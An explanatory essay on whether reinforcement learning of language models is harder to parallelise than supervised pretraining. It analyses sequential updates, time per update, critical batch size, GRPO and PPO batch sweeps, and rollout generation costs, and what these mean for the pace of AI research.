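# Whether reinforcement learning is harder to parallelise than supervised training, and what that implies for the speed of AI research

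## How the two kinds of training work, and what "harder to parallelise" can mean

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that store everything it has learned, in many small updates. The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token of existing text. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and each update makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

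Supervised training is any training on examples that already contain the right answer, and pretraining is the largest case of it. Supervised training and RL both run on large clusters of chips. In both, each update starts from the weights that the previous update produced, so the updates have to happen in order. Extra chips can shorten this sequence in some ways but not in others. Whether the need to update in order limits RL more than supervised training depends partly on what happens inside an update and partly on what "harder" means.

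### One update of supervised training

In supervised training, the data exist before the run begins. In the forward pass, a batch of text passes through the model's layers, and at every position the model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the actual next tokens. The backward pass works from the last layer to the first and computes the gradient, which shows the direction to change each weight to lower the loss, and how steeply the loss would fall. The chips average their gradients, the optimiser adjusts each weight slightly, and the process repeats with the next batch.

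Supervised training spreads over hardware so well because of teacher forcing, which *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) defines as predicting each token from the true preceding text instead of the model's own earlier predictions. The model can predict the 900th token of an article without first predicting the previous 899, because the real tokens are already available. Causal masking prevents the model from using later text when it makes each prediction. With both techniques, as *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) explains, a single forward pass produces the predictions for a whole sequence in parallel. An article of a thousand tokens gives about a thousand predictions at once, and a batch of sixteen million tokens gives about sixteen million.

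### One update of RL

In RL nobody has written the training text yet. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about RL runs that failed, walks through one update in six stages plus a seventh that is easy to forget:

1. The software draws a batch of prompts, for example competition mathematics problems.
2. The policy, which is the model in training, writes several complete attempts at each prompt. An attempt is called a rollout. The software also records the probability that the policy gave to every token it chose.
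3. A grader turns each finished rollout into a reward. For mathematics this can be a program that compares the final answer with the known one.
4. Simple arithmetic turns the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse a rollout did than some baseline.
5. A forward pass over the finished rollouts gives the current probability of each token, and the loss combines these with the recorded probabilities and the advantages.
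6. A backward pass and a change of the weights follow, just as in supervised training.
7. The trainer sends the new weights to the machines that generate text, which usually run separate software built for fast generation.

Stage 2 has no counterpart in pretraining. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model cannot compute token u + 1 before it has token u, so one rollout on its own offers little parallel work. Once the rollouts exist, stages 5 and 6 process many positions of many rollouts in parallel. Tasks that involve tools add another wait, because after the policy runs a command, it cannot decide what to do next until the environment (the software or world in which it acts) responds.

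The other difference is that a pretraining batch is the same text whatever the model has learned so far, while an RL batch is generated by the policy being trained. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* that each update changes the policy, so the system has to keep generating fresh rollouts between updates, whereas supervised training goes over fixed data.

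Two algorithms account for most of the RL runs in this literature, and they differ mainly in the baseline of stage 4. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect from each point in a rollout, and the advantage measures how far the outcome exceeded that estimate. PPO also compares each token's new probability with the recorded one and gives no further credit for moving the ratio outside a narrow band, usually 10 or 20 per cent either side of one. This limit lets a run make several updates from the same rollouts. In *Lecture 4* of an online course on the subject, Lambert gives two to six passes over each batch as a typical range. PPO needs a lot of memory, though. For a model of seven billion parameters, Lambert counts four networks of about 14 gigabytes each, before the extra memory used for training.

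Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the limit on how far the policy can change but drops the critic. The policy makes a group of attempts at the same prompt, and the advantage of each is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of eight attempts are right and get a reward of 1, while the other six are wrong and get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing, although generating it took as much computation as any other group.

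### Time as a product

Call K the number of updates that must follow one another before the model reaches some target, and t the time that one update takes. The wall-clock time of the run is then

T = K × t.

For supervised training, t covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the exchange of gradients. For an RL run whose phases run one after another, Gholipour and colleagues add up the time each update spends on rollout, grading, updating the policy and sending out the weights, then sum over all updates to get the total time. Here t is the average of that total per update. If a run makes several updates from one batch of rollouts, or if generation and updating overlap (asynchronous RL), t is just the average interval between updates.

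K and t can differ enormously between runs. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, estimates that training LLaMA-3 70B, an open model from Meta, on 15 trillion tokens would take about 17 days with batches of 16 million tokens on roughly 18,800 of Google's chips. That comes to some 940,000 updates of about 1.6 seconds each. Li and colleagues, at Tencent, trained a 30-billion-parameter model with GRPO until it scored about 77 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems. One of their runs needed 120 updates in 11.9 hours, or about six minutes per update. These figures can't be used to rank the two methods, because the RL run only adjusted an already pretrained model, on different hardware and towards a different goal. But they show that a comparison needs both K and t, since the RL run made far fewer updates and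 each took far longer.

Extra chips shorten t by dividing up the work of a single update. There are several ways to cut it:

| Method | What it divides among the chips |
|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The batch: each chip processes its own examples |
| Tensor parallelism | The weight matrices inside a layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | The layers: each group of chips holds a few of them |
| Expert parallelism | The alternative sub-networks in models that send each token to only some of them |

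*Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) argues that this list of four methods is complete for the matrix multiplications that make up most of the work. Under all four, a layer still needs the output of the layer before it, and a batch still needs the weights updated by the previous batch. Each chip also needs a large enough share of the batch, or it spends its time waiting for the network. The textbook puts this minimum at 850 tokens per chip for one of Google's designs with favourable wiring, so its 16-million-token batch can be split across at most about 18,800 chips with data parallelism alone.

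The same methods work on the training half of an RL update. In the generating half, more chips can generate more rollouts at the same time. Splitting the model's matrices across chips can also speed up each token somewhat, and some systems draft several tokens ahead and check them together. Even with these methods, later tokens in a long rollout still depend on earlier ones.

When more chips can no longer shorten t, the time per update, they may still reduce K, the number of updates. The gradient from one batch is a noisy estimate, and a larger batch gives a better one, which justifies a larger step. In the ideal case, one update on a batch n times as large makes as much progress as n updates. Li and colleagues cite a 2017 case from image recognition, in which Goyal and colleagues cut a training run from 29 hours on 8 graphics processors to one hour on 256. The batch grew 32-fold and the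 number of updates fell 32-fold, while each update took about as long as before and accuracy stayed the same. Beyond a certain point, called the critical batch size, more data per update saves few further updates.

Using a larger batch without adding hardware reduces the number of sequential updates, K, but increases the time each one takes, t. When Li and colleagues raised their batch from 1,024 responses to 8,192 on the same machines, K fell eightfold, from 120 to 15, but t rose from six minutes to about 34. The run still took 29 per cent less time, 8.4 hours instead of 11.9, because generating many responses together uses the chips more efficiently.

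Amdahl's law, an old result in computer architecture, covers the case where hardware speeds up only part of a job. If that part takes a fraction p of the original time and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Take an RL update of 100 seconds in which generation takes 85, a share that Gholipour and colleagues report from an earlier measurement. Generation at twice the speed brings the update down to 57.5 seconds. At ten times the speed it takes 23.5 seconds, and if generation took no time at all the update would still last 15, so the gain can never exceed a factor of 6.7. In Gholipour and colleagues' own test, with shorter answers, generation took only 49 per cent of the time, and there the ceiling is just under 2. The law assumes a job of fixed size. Labs with more chips often choose a bigger job, such as a larger batch, and then the limit moves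 to how much good the extra work does.

### Four claims about parallelism, and one about something else

"RL is harder to parallelise" can be a claim about K, namely that an RL run needs more updates in a row and that larger batches cannot replace them. Lambert puts the noise in RL gradients orders of magnitude above that of supervised training. This noise does not by itself support the claim, because a noisier gradient gains more from averaging over a larger batch.

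"Harder to parallelise" can also be a claim about t. An update that includes a long rollout, a test suite and a transfer of weights may have a minimum duration however many chips are used, even if the run needs very few such updates.

Engineers who call RL harder to parallelise often mean that it leaves hardware idle. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a system for large RL runs, explains that when generation and training take turns, the trainer waits for the slowest rollout in the batch and then the generating machines wait for the trainer. This wastes money, but idle chips do not by themselves delay anything. A company with chips to spare could leave half of them unused and finish on the same day. Pretraining can also leave chips idle. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, a simple pretraining pipeline with four groups of layers and a batch cut into four pieces leaves its chips idle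 43 per cent of the time. Cutting the batch into 32 pieces reduces that to 9 per cent, and newer schedules can eliminate the idle time.

A shortage of suitable tasks also limits how large a useful RL batch can get, however many chips are available. Doubling a pretraining batch means reading twice as much text from storage, while doubling an RL batch takes twice as many rollouts, each of which needs its own isolated environment if the model acts over many turns. The tasks must also be of the right difficulty, since a problem that the policy always or never solves gives GRPO no learning signal. Li and colleagues started from a public collection of mathematics problems and had 4,853 left after filtering out both kinds. Verma's first serious run used a task that was too hard for the model and earned a reward of exactly zero for 156 updates.

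The remaining claim is that RL learns less from each unit of computation. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that training on long chains of reasoning yields less than one bit of information per 10,000 generated tokens. This inefficiency may well add more to the cost of RL than anything else does, but it is a separate issue from parallelism. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) compares many easy puzzles with one hard one. The total computation may be equal, but more processors speed up only the easy puzzles. If RL needed a hundred times the computation and all the extra work could run in parallel, a hundred times the chips would finish it in the same time.

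RL may be easier to distribute than supervised training in at least one respect. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* argues that RL is better suited than pretraining to running across several data centres, because generation and learning can happen in separate clusters that exchange data less often. This allows more choice in where to put the chips, but each update can still take a long time.

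These meanings matter to different degrees for the speed of research. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, says that experiments have "serial depth", meaning that some of their computations must wait for earlier ones. More computing power lets a laboratory run more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment takes something like a faster chip. K and t determine how long a researcher waits for a result. Idle chips and low learning per unit of computation reduce how many runs a laboratory's budget can cover at once, although if all its chips are already in use, wasted computation also causes delays.

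## How many updates must follow one another

A larger batch is the main way to reduce K, the number of updates that must happen in sequence. In RL, the size of the possible reduction depends largely on how noisy the gradient is and how far the weights can safely move in one step.

### Gradient noise and the critical batch size

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived how much a larger batch can help. Let G be the true gradient, the average over all the data the model might see. A batch of B examples gives an estimate that equals G on average and has a variance of Σ/B, where Σ is the variance between single examples. If the optimiser takes a step of size ε along this estimate, the loss changes on average by

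−ε|G|² + ½ε² (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B).

The first term is the gain from moving downhill, and the rest is the cost of overshooting. H, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. Noise adds to the cost because part of every step goes in a random direction, and only this part shrinks as the batch grows. With the best ε for each batch size, the improvement per update is

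(improvement with an exact gradient) / (1 + B_noise/B), where B_noise = tr(HΣ) / GᵀHG.

If the curvature is the same in every direction, H cancels and B_noise becomes tr(Σ)/|G|², the variance of the gradient between examples divided by the squared length of the average gradient. This ratio is called the gradient noise scale.

If each update makes only 1/(1 + B_noise/B) of the possible progress, the run needs (1 + B_noise/B) times as many updates. Over a whole run this gives

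K = K_min (1 + B_crit/B).

K_min is the number of updates the run would need if every gradient were exact. B_crit, the critical batch size, is roughly the noise scale averaged over the run. A run of K updates at batch size B uses K × B samples, which equals K_min (B + B_crit). When B = B_crit, the run therefore takes twice the minimum number of both updates and samples.

With invented values of K_min = 1,000 and B_crit = 8,000, the formula gives:

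| Batch size | Updates in a row | Samples used |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 9 million |
| 8,000 | 2,000 | 16 million |
| 64,000 | 1,125 | 72 million |

The first eightfold increase in batch size cuts the number of updates by a factor of 4.5 and requires less than twice as much data. The next eightfold increase cuts the remaining updates by less than half and requires 4.5 times as much data. The run needs at least 1,000 updates, however large the batch.

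Noise raises B_crit but does not affect K_min, which depends on the slope and curvature of the loss. Suppose another task has the same K_min and a hundred times the noise, so that its B_crit is 800,000. It needs 801,000 updates with batches of 1,000, but only 2,000 with batches of 800,000, which is as many as the quieter task needs with batches of 8,000. The noisy task then takes a hundred times as much computation, but a company with enough machines could finish both on the same day.

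Rare rewards work the same way. In a plain policy gradient with a pass-or-fail reward, only successful rollouts contribute. If the policy succeeds with probability p, the average gradient shrinks in proportion to p and its square in proportion to p², while the variance shrinks only in proportion to p. The noise scale therefore grows as 1/p. A task the policy solves once in 10,000 attempts has about a hundred times the noise scale of one it solves once in 100, all else being equal. It needs about a hundred times as many rollouts per update, and they can all run in parallel.

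McCandlish and colleagues are frank that the derivation rests on "many unfounded assumptions". It treats the loss as quadratic around the current weights, uses plain gradient descent and supposes that someone has found the best step size for every batch size. It also supposes that examples come from a fixed distribution, which is false in RL. To see how much this matters, McCandlish and colleagues trained models on a range of tasks at many batch sizes, searched for the best learning rate at each, and counted the updates needed to reach set levels of performance. The counts mostly followed the formula, and the noise scale predicted the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten. Some of their measurements:

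| Task | Unit | Critical batch size early in training | Average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (image recognition) | images | 1,000 | 15,000 |
| Billion Word (text prediction) | tokens | 700 | 100,000 |
| Atari games (RL) | frames | 100–1,000 | 400–8,000 |
| Dota 2, one against one (RL) | frames | 50,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Dota 2, five against five (RL) | frames | no measurement | more than 8,000,000 |

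The critical batch sizes in this selection don't separate supervised training from RL. Atari is near the bottom, and Dota, a complex team battle game, is far above everything else. The Dota figure is the batch size OpenAI's team was using, so it is a lower bound, and the noise scale for that version of the game was 24 million frames. Neighbouring frames of one game resemble each other and share an outcome, so a frame provides less information than an independent image. Even so, a gap of several hundredfold between two RL tasks is hard to reconcile with any general rule that RL needs small batches.

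The noise scale for Dota was about a thousand times that for Atari, but training a Dota agent took far fewer than a thousand times as many updates. McCandlish and colleagues suggested from this that much of the extra computation that stronger RL agents need might run in parallel. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI's full account of the project, supports this only in part. Larger batches sped up training considerably, but less than in proportion to the extra hardware. The speedup was greater for reaching a higher skill level than a lower one, as expected if the noise scale grows during training. Both levels were reached early in a run that went much further, so it is unclear how well larger batches would have substituted for more updates in most of the run.

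### How far larger batches shorten pretraining

For language models, the critical batch size depends mainly on how much text the model trains on. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on web text and counted the updates each batch size needed to reach a target loss. They define the critical batch size more strictly than McCandlish and colleagues do, as the point where a run needs 20 per cent more data than it would at an efficient small batch, rather than 100 per cent more. By the formula, the 20 per cent point is about a fifth of B_crit, or 1,600 in the invented example.

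When Zhang and colleagues increased model size and data together, the critical batch size grew as the 0.47th power of the number of parameters. Their fitted curve rises from about 750 sequences of 512 tokens (0.4 million tokens) for the smallest model to about 2,600 sequences (1.3 million tokens) for the largest. When they held the data fixed, the power dropped to 0.087, so a model 14 times as large could use batches only about a quarter larger. A model of fixed size could use clearly larger batches when it was trained on more text. Their theoretical explanation for the weak effect of model size is that, beyond a certain width, a network's path through training hardly depends on how wide it is.

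*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) summarises the effect of data on batch size as a square-root law. If the batch can grow with the square root of the data, the number of updates, which is data divided by batch size, also grows with the square root. A run on a hundred times as much text would need ten times as many updates in a row. The number of sequential updates in pretraining therefore grows with scale, but much more slowly than the data.

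Merrill and colleagues doubted that the noise scale was a good proxy for the critical batch size, because its derivation assumes plain gradient descent. Language models are usually trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight. They therefore measured the critical batch size directly. They took saved checkpoints of two open models, OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B, and started several short runs from each with different batch sizes, raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, as is usual for Adam. After two billion tokens, they looked for the largest batch size whose loss was still within 0.01 of the loss at smaller batch sizes.

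This limit was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly, and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens. It followed much the same course in both models. The noise scale at the same checkpoints was several orders of magnitude too low, and for the larger model it did not follow the same trend. That is a good reason to trust direct counts of updates over noise measurements when both exist. The exact height of the plateau is less certain, because Merrill and colleagues chose the tolerance of 0.01 arbitrarily and a longer test might have given large batches more time to catch up.

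A run that starts with a small batch and doubles it as the limit rises can use a large batch for most of training without wasting data early on. Trained this way, OLMo 1B took 43 per cent fewer updates than the original run and ended with a slightly lower loss.

The 16-million-token batch in the LLaMA-3 example is close to that plateau, so the figure of nearly one million updates is already based on batches about as large as OLMo could use efficiently.

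### How far larger batches shorten RL

The most direct evidence for language models is the full batch sweep by Li and colleagues at Tencent, which includes the GRPO runs of 120 and 15 updates on a 30-billion-parameter model. It covered seven batch sizes, always with eight rollouts per prompt, and the learning rate rose with the square root of the batch. The table shows when each run reached the target score of about 77 per cent:

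| Prompts per update | Rollouts per update | Updates to target | Rollouts used | Score at that update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 512 | 200 | 102,400 | 78.8% |
| 128 | 1,024 | 120 | 122,880 | 77.5% |
| 256 | 2,048 | 60 | 122,880 | 76.7% |
| 512 | 4,096 | 30 | 122,880 | 78.6% |
| 1,024 | 8,192 | 15 | 122,880 | 77.2% |
| 2,048 | 16,384 | 12 | 196,608 | 79.6% |
| 4,096 | 32,768 | 6 | 196,608 | 78.0% |

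Each doubling of the batch from 128 to 1,024 prompts halved the number of updates and left the total number of rollouts unchanged. At 2,048 prompts, the run needed 1.6 times as many rollouts. So for this model and these problems, larger batches can replace updates with almost no extra rollouts only up to a batch size somewhere between 8,192 and 16,384 rollouts.

The learning rate has to change along with the batch size. When Li and colleagues doubled the batch from 128 to 256 prompts but kept the learning rate the same, the run took 100 updates instead of 60 and used 67 per cent more rollouts than the original. An engineer who tried only this setup might well conclude that large batches don't work in RL.

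The length of the gradient gives a rough check on the limit. While noise dominates, doubling the batch should make the gradient about 0.71 times as long, because the random parts cancel. The measured lengths followed this closely up to 1,024 prompts. Between 2,048 and 4,096 prompts the factor was 0.82, which means much of the remaining gradient was signal. If the variance formula holds, this implies a noise scale of about 30,000 rollouts. That estimate comes from medians and could easily be off by a factor of two, but it roughly agrees with the limit in the table.

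The runs with 128 to 1,024 prompts matched exactly in rollouts partly because the measurement was coarse. Li and colleagues compared the runs at checkpoints about 40,000 rollouts apart, and the shared figure of 122,880 is three such intervals, so differences of tens of thousands of rollouts could have gone undetected. The factor of 1.6 is uncertain for the same reason. The run with 2,048 prompts was already 2.6 points past the target when it was recorded, so it probably needed fewer rollouts than the table shows. Li and colleagues also set the learning rate by a rule instead of searching for the best one at each size, and the largest batches might have done better with a different setting. All the GRPO runs used one model, one set of 4,853 mathematics problems and a fixed set of machines. The fixed machines affect how many hours each run took, but not how many updates it needed.

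A second sweep at Tencent used PPO, a different model and 13,405 problems in mathematics, science and logic. The learning curves matched from 256 to 2,048 rollouts per update, but not at 4,096. The limit was lower than with GRPO, but the model and the problems also changed, so the difference can't be attributed to PPO.

Under the formula, K can never be smaller than K_min. One of the GRPO runs reached the target in six updates, so K_min for this task was below six, if the formula applies here at all. Very little of the training had to happen in sequence, but the training was also short, because the starting model was already capable and the problems had been filtered to ones it sometimes solved.

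#### Where the noise comes from

A GRPO batch can grow through more prompts or more rollouts of each prompt. *Critical Batch Size for LLM Policy Optimization*, by Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, extends the noise-scale theory to this case by separating the noise due to differences between prompts from the noise due to differences between rollouts of the same prompt. In their experiments, the noise between rollouts dominated. The effective batch size is then approximately the total number of rollouts, however they are divided among prompts. Li and colleagues likewise found that the learning curves for 128 prompts with 8 rollouts each and 64 prompts with 16 rollouts each nearly coincided.

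This makes the shortage of suitable tasks less of a limit on batch size. At 4,096 prompts, each update in the Tencent sweep used most of the 4,853 problems, so few were left to add. If extra rollouts of the same prompts reduce the noise about as well as new prompts do, a lab can keep enlarging the batch with the problems it has. But Li and colleagues tested only groups of 8 and 16 rollouts, and at some point the differences between prompts must become the larger source of noise.

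Bansal and colleagues also found that reusing old rollouts raises the critical batch size substantially, which they consider a practical advantage for parallel training. In their model, reused rollouts add noise because the policy has changed since it produced them. By the formula, more noise means that increasing the batch size keeps helping up to a larger size, but also that a batch of a given size needs more updates. Reuse still helps because the old rollouts already exist, so adding them to the batch takes little extra compute.

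*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the number of updates on one fixed set of rollouts. With a batch size of 32, 1,259 updates gave an average score of 44.2 per cent on five mathematics tests. With a batch size of 256, 157 updates, about an eighth as many, gave 41.9 per cent, which is 2.3 points lower. In another comparison, 4,096 updates with only four rounds of generation scored 48.0 per cent, slightly above the 47.3 per cent for eight rounds. A run can therefore make many updates while stopping only a few times to generate new data, and generation is often the slower part.

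The algorithm also affects how much noise there is. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared GRPO with PPO, which uses a critic to reduce noise. They trained a model to carry out tasks in a computer terminal, with 200 updates in every run. PPO with 128 rollouts per update did as well as GRPO with 512, using about a quarter of the computation. At 2,048 rollouts per update the difference in scores disappeared, so a critic and a large batch are partial substitutes.

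However, a larger batch can't correct a gradient that is wrong on average. An imperfect critic introduces this bias, and Wei and colleagues found that versions of PPO relying heavily on the critic usually fell behind GRPO with large batches. They also found that noise grows with the length of the task. On short mathematics problems, GRPO did best with 1,024 rollouts per update, and batches of 4,096 used more computation without scoring higher. That limit is several times lower than at Tencent, for a model a tenth of the size, but scores were compared after a fixed 800 updates, which could have hidden a large batch reaching the same score in fewer updates.

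#### A less favourable result

The Tencent runs made one update from each batch of rollouts. Many labs instead split each batch into parts and update once on each part, to learn more from the same rollouts. *Two Clocks* (Li, Quan and colleagues, 2026), by a separate group, studied this practice with a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, mostly with eight updates per batch. It used the same square-root rule for the learning rate and checked the model every 8,192 rollouts, about five times as often as Tencent's shared checkpoints.

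Larger batches did need more rollouts in these runs. Even with a single update per batch, runs with 4,096 rollouts per batch needed 20 to 45 per cent more rollouts in total than runs with 512. The number of updates still fell by a factor of roughly 5.5 to 6.5, compared with 8 if the total number of rollouts had stayed the same. With eight updates per batch and the highest learning rate, the larger batch needed 2.3 times as many rollouts, so the number of updates fell only about 3.4-fold. The increase was largest for a general-purpose model of the same size, which needed 6.2 times as many rollouts with the larger batch, so an eightfold increase in batch size cut the number of updates by only about a fifth.

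*Two Clocks* attributes this to step length. Under the square-root rule, a large batch takes fewer, longer steps, and on a curved loss a longer step wastes more of its movement by overshooting. When the learning rate rose tenfold, the estimated critical batch size fell from about 9,000 rollouts to about 2,000. The measured noise scale was at least 60 times larger than the batches behind each update, so noise was not the obstacle. At that ratio, McCandlish and colleagues' formula would predict almost perfect substitution, but it assumes the best possible step size, whereas the square-root rule set the step size in these runs.

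How far a policy can safely move in one update may thus limit K before noise does. When the group removed GRPO's limit on how far each token's probability can change, runs with batches of 4,096 collapsed after 56 to 80 updates and runs with batches of 512 after 648. Counted in rollouts, both collapsed at about the same point, between 30,000 and 50,000. With the limit in place, runs with large batches lasted longest. A run that started with batches of 512 and switched to 4,096 or 8,192 after a quarter of the rollouts ended with results close to those of the best fixed batch size. Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in pretraining.

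Both sets of results can be right. The coarse checkpoints at Tencent could hide a penalty of 20 per cent, but are unlikely to hide one of 100 per cent. The models also differ twentyfold in size, and the largest penalties in *Two Clocks* come with several updates per batch or with other starting models. Together, the results suggest that an RL run can use fewer updates with larger batches, up to a few thousand rollouts per batch, usually with a modest increase in data, and that the size of this increase depends heavily on the training recipe.

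### Whether moving data rules out large batches

According to an older argument, RL cannot use large batches at all, because each update changes the policy and therefore the data. A precise gradient for the current policy may soon be out of date, so many small updates would adapt better to the changing data. Park (2026), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling*, calls this the conventional wisdom but accepts it only for the early part of training.

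Park measured how fast the target moves as the share of situations in which the agent's preferred action changed between updates. In Atari games this share was high at first and fell as the agent improved, while the gradient noise scale rose. Park's method keeps the batch small while behaviour is changing quickly and enlarges it as behaviour settles. It beat all three fixed batch sizes in seven of ten Atari games, though often by less than the spread between repeated runs. With larger neural networks, a fixed batch of 16,384 samples did worse than the default of 4,096 in most games, and the adaptive method beat both in most games.

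These results are weak evidence that large batches harm learning. Every agent trained for the same 20 million game steps, so an agent with a batch four times as large made a quarter as many updates. The formula predicts a lower final score in that case for any batch above the critical size, in both supervised training and RL. To show that larger batches cannot replace updates when the data change during training, Park would have had to train the large-batch agents to the same score and compare the number of updates. And with the ordinary network, the larger fixed batch of 8,192 beat the default in eight of the ten games.

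A better test is whether different batch sizes give the same learning curve when plotted against the amount of data. *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman, 2021) calls an algorithm batch size-invariant if adjusting its other settings can largely make up for a change in batch size. Doubling the batch then halves the number of updates. Plain gradient descent is batch size-invariant up to the critical batch size, but standard PPO is not, which the paper traces to a detail of the algorithm.

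PPO compares the current policy with an old one, both to correct for the data having come from an older version of the policy and to stop the policy from changing too fast. Standard PPO uses the same old version for both. When the batch grows, that version stays in use for more data, which unintentionally changes how strongly PPO limits policy change. Hilton and colleagues kept the version that produced the data for the correction, but limited policy change using a running average of recent weights, whose age they could set independently.

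They then trained agents on 16 video games with 256 copies of each game running in parallel, and again with 64, 16, 4 and 1. Each fourfold cut in copies meant four times as many updates on the same total data. The final scores with 256 copies and with one differed by 0.052 on a normalised scale, or by 0.019 without one game that had odd results. Running 256 copies instead of one therefore replaced every 256 updates with one, with almost no loss in performance, even though the data kept changing throughout training. Adjusting the learning rate mattered most, as it did later at Tencent.

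Hilton and colleagues only tested batch sizes at or below their usual one, so their experiment shows that the exchange works below the critical batch size but does not locate that size. It is still evidence against the idea that moving data is a general reason to keep batches small. Moving data is probably less of a problem for language models than for game-playing agents, because RL on a language model starts from a pretrained policy that already behaves sensibly, while an Atari agent starts from random play. Park has not yet tried the adaptive method on language models.

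### RL and pretraining side by side

Park also observes that labs use much smaller batches for RL on language models than for pretraining. That may describe common practice, but the measured limits don't show such a gap. The table converts these limits to tokens using the maximum rollout length, so the RL figures in the last column are upper bounds.

| Study | Training | Meaning of the limit | Limit in samples | Limit in tokens |
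|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining, 1.2 billion parameters | 20% more data | about 2,600 sequences | 1.3 million |
| Merrill and colleagues | Pretraining, 1 and 7 billion parameters | Loss within 0.01 of smaller batches | about 4,096 documents | 17 million |
| Li and colleagues (Tencent) | GRPO, 30 billion parameters | Last size with no visible extra data | 8,192 rollouts | at most 134 million |
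| *Two Clocks* | GRPO, 1.5 billion parameters, eight updates per batch | Fitted curve, learning rate set by rule | 2,000–9,000 rollouts | at most 6–28 million |

The limits for RL and pretraining are of the same order when counted in samples, but RL's may well be higher when counted in tokens. If the Tencent rollouts averaged 4,000 tokens (an invented figure), a batch of 8,192 would hold 33 million tokens, about twice the plateau that Merrill and colleagues found. Neither unit gives a quite fair comparison. Every token of a pretraining document has its own correct answer, while all the tokens of a GRPO rollout share a single reward. A rollout therefore holds far less independent information than a document of the same length, so averaging out the noise takes more tokens.

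None of these studies measured RL and supervised training on the same model with the same definition of the limit. A fair comparison would train two copies of one model on the same problems, one from worked solutions and the other by RL. It would search for the best learning rate at every batch size and count the updates each copy needs to reach the same score. Without such a test, the gap between the six to 200 updates in the Tencent sweep and the nearly one million in the LLaMA-3 example is weak evidence of how the two methods differ.

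The RL runs in these studies took few updates, and larger batches could usually reduce the number further. Long RL runs at the leading labs, or runs that teach a model something it almost never manages at first, could have a much larger K_min, and none of these sweeps covers such a case. The measured runs took a long time because each update was slow. Tencent's six-update run took 14 hours on its fixed set of machines, or two hours and twenty minutes per update. More machines would have shortened each update, but not below the time that the longest rollout needs.

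## How long one update takes when the model must first produce its data

The time per update, t, is the best support for the claim that RL is harder to parallelise. In synchronous RL, every update must wait for all the rollouts in its batch, and adding machines does little to shorten the longest rollout.

### Why one rollout cannot be split

Ordinary generation of n tokens takes n sequential passes through the network, however much parallel hardware is available, because each token depends on the ones before it (*Self-Orchestrating Language Models*, 2026). In tasks with tools, waiting for the environment's replies adds to this time.

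A training pass over finished text avoids this sequence and is far quicker. *Inference Arithmetic*, a talk on the speed of language models, gives theoretical times for a model of 69 billion parameters. Processing a finished text of 1,024 tokens takes 36.6 milliseconds, while generating 1,024 new tokens takes 13 seconds, more than 350 times as long. Training also needs a backward pass, which usually takes about twice as long as the forward pass and brings the total to about a tenth of a second. Real systems reach 20 to 50 per cent of the theoretical throughput.

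### Why extra rollouts are cheap

Generation is slow mainly because of memory. For every new token, the chips must read all the model's weights, plus a cache of intermediate results for the earlier tokens of each rollout. In the talk's example, the weights take up 69.3 gigabytes and the caches of 64 rollouts another 16.1. The memory delivers 6,700 gigabytes per second, so each token takes

(69.3 + 16.1) / 6,700 = 0.01275 seconds.

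The arithmetic units spend most of this time waiting for data. With one rollout instead of 64, the cache shrinks to about a quarter of a gigabyte, but the weights stay the same size, so a token still takes 10.4 milliseconds, or about 96 tokens per second. Running 64 rollouts together would slow each one by less than a fifth, to 78 tokens per second, but would raise total output about 52-fold, to about 5,000 tokens per second.

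*Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in measurements of an eight-billion-parameter model on eight chips, with the weights split across pairs of chips. Generating one rollout took 15.4 milliseconds per token. Generating 128 at once took 24.4 milliseconds per token in each rollout, so the model produced about 80 times as many tokens per second.

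This is why larger batches made Tencent's runs faster even without more machines. When Li and colleagues raised the batch in the PPO runs from 256 rollouts to 1,024, collection time rose from 39 seconds to 68, so four times the rollouts took only 1.74 times as long. The gain was smaller with GRPO, where four times the rollouts took 2.93 times as long. The training half of the update had no such gain. Doubling the batch made it take 2.06 times as long, because training already keeps the arithmetic units busy.

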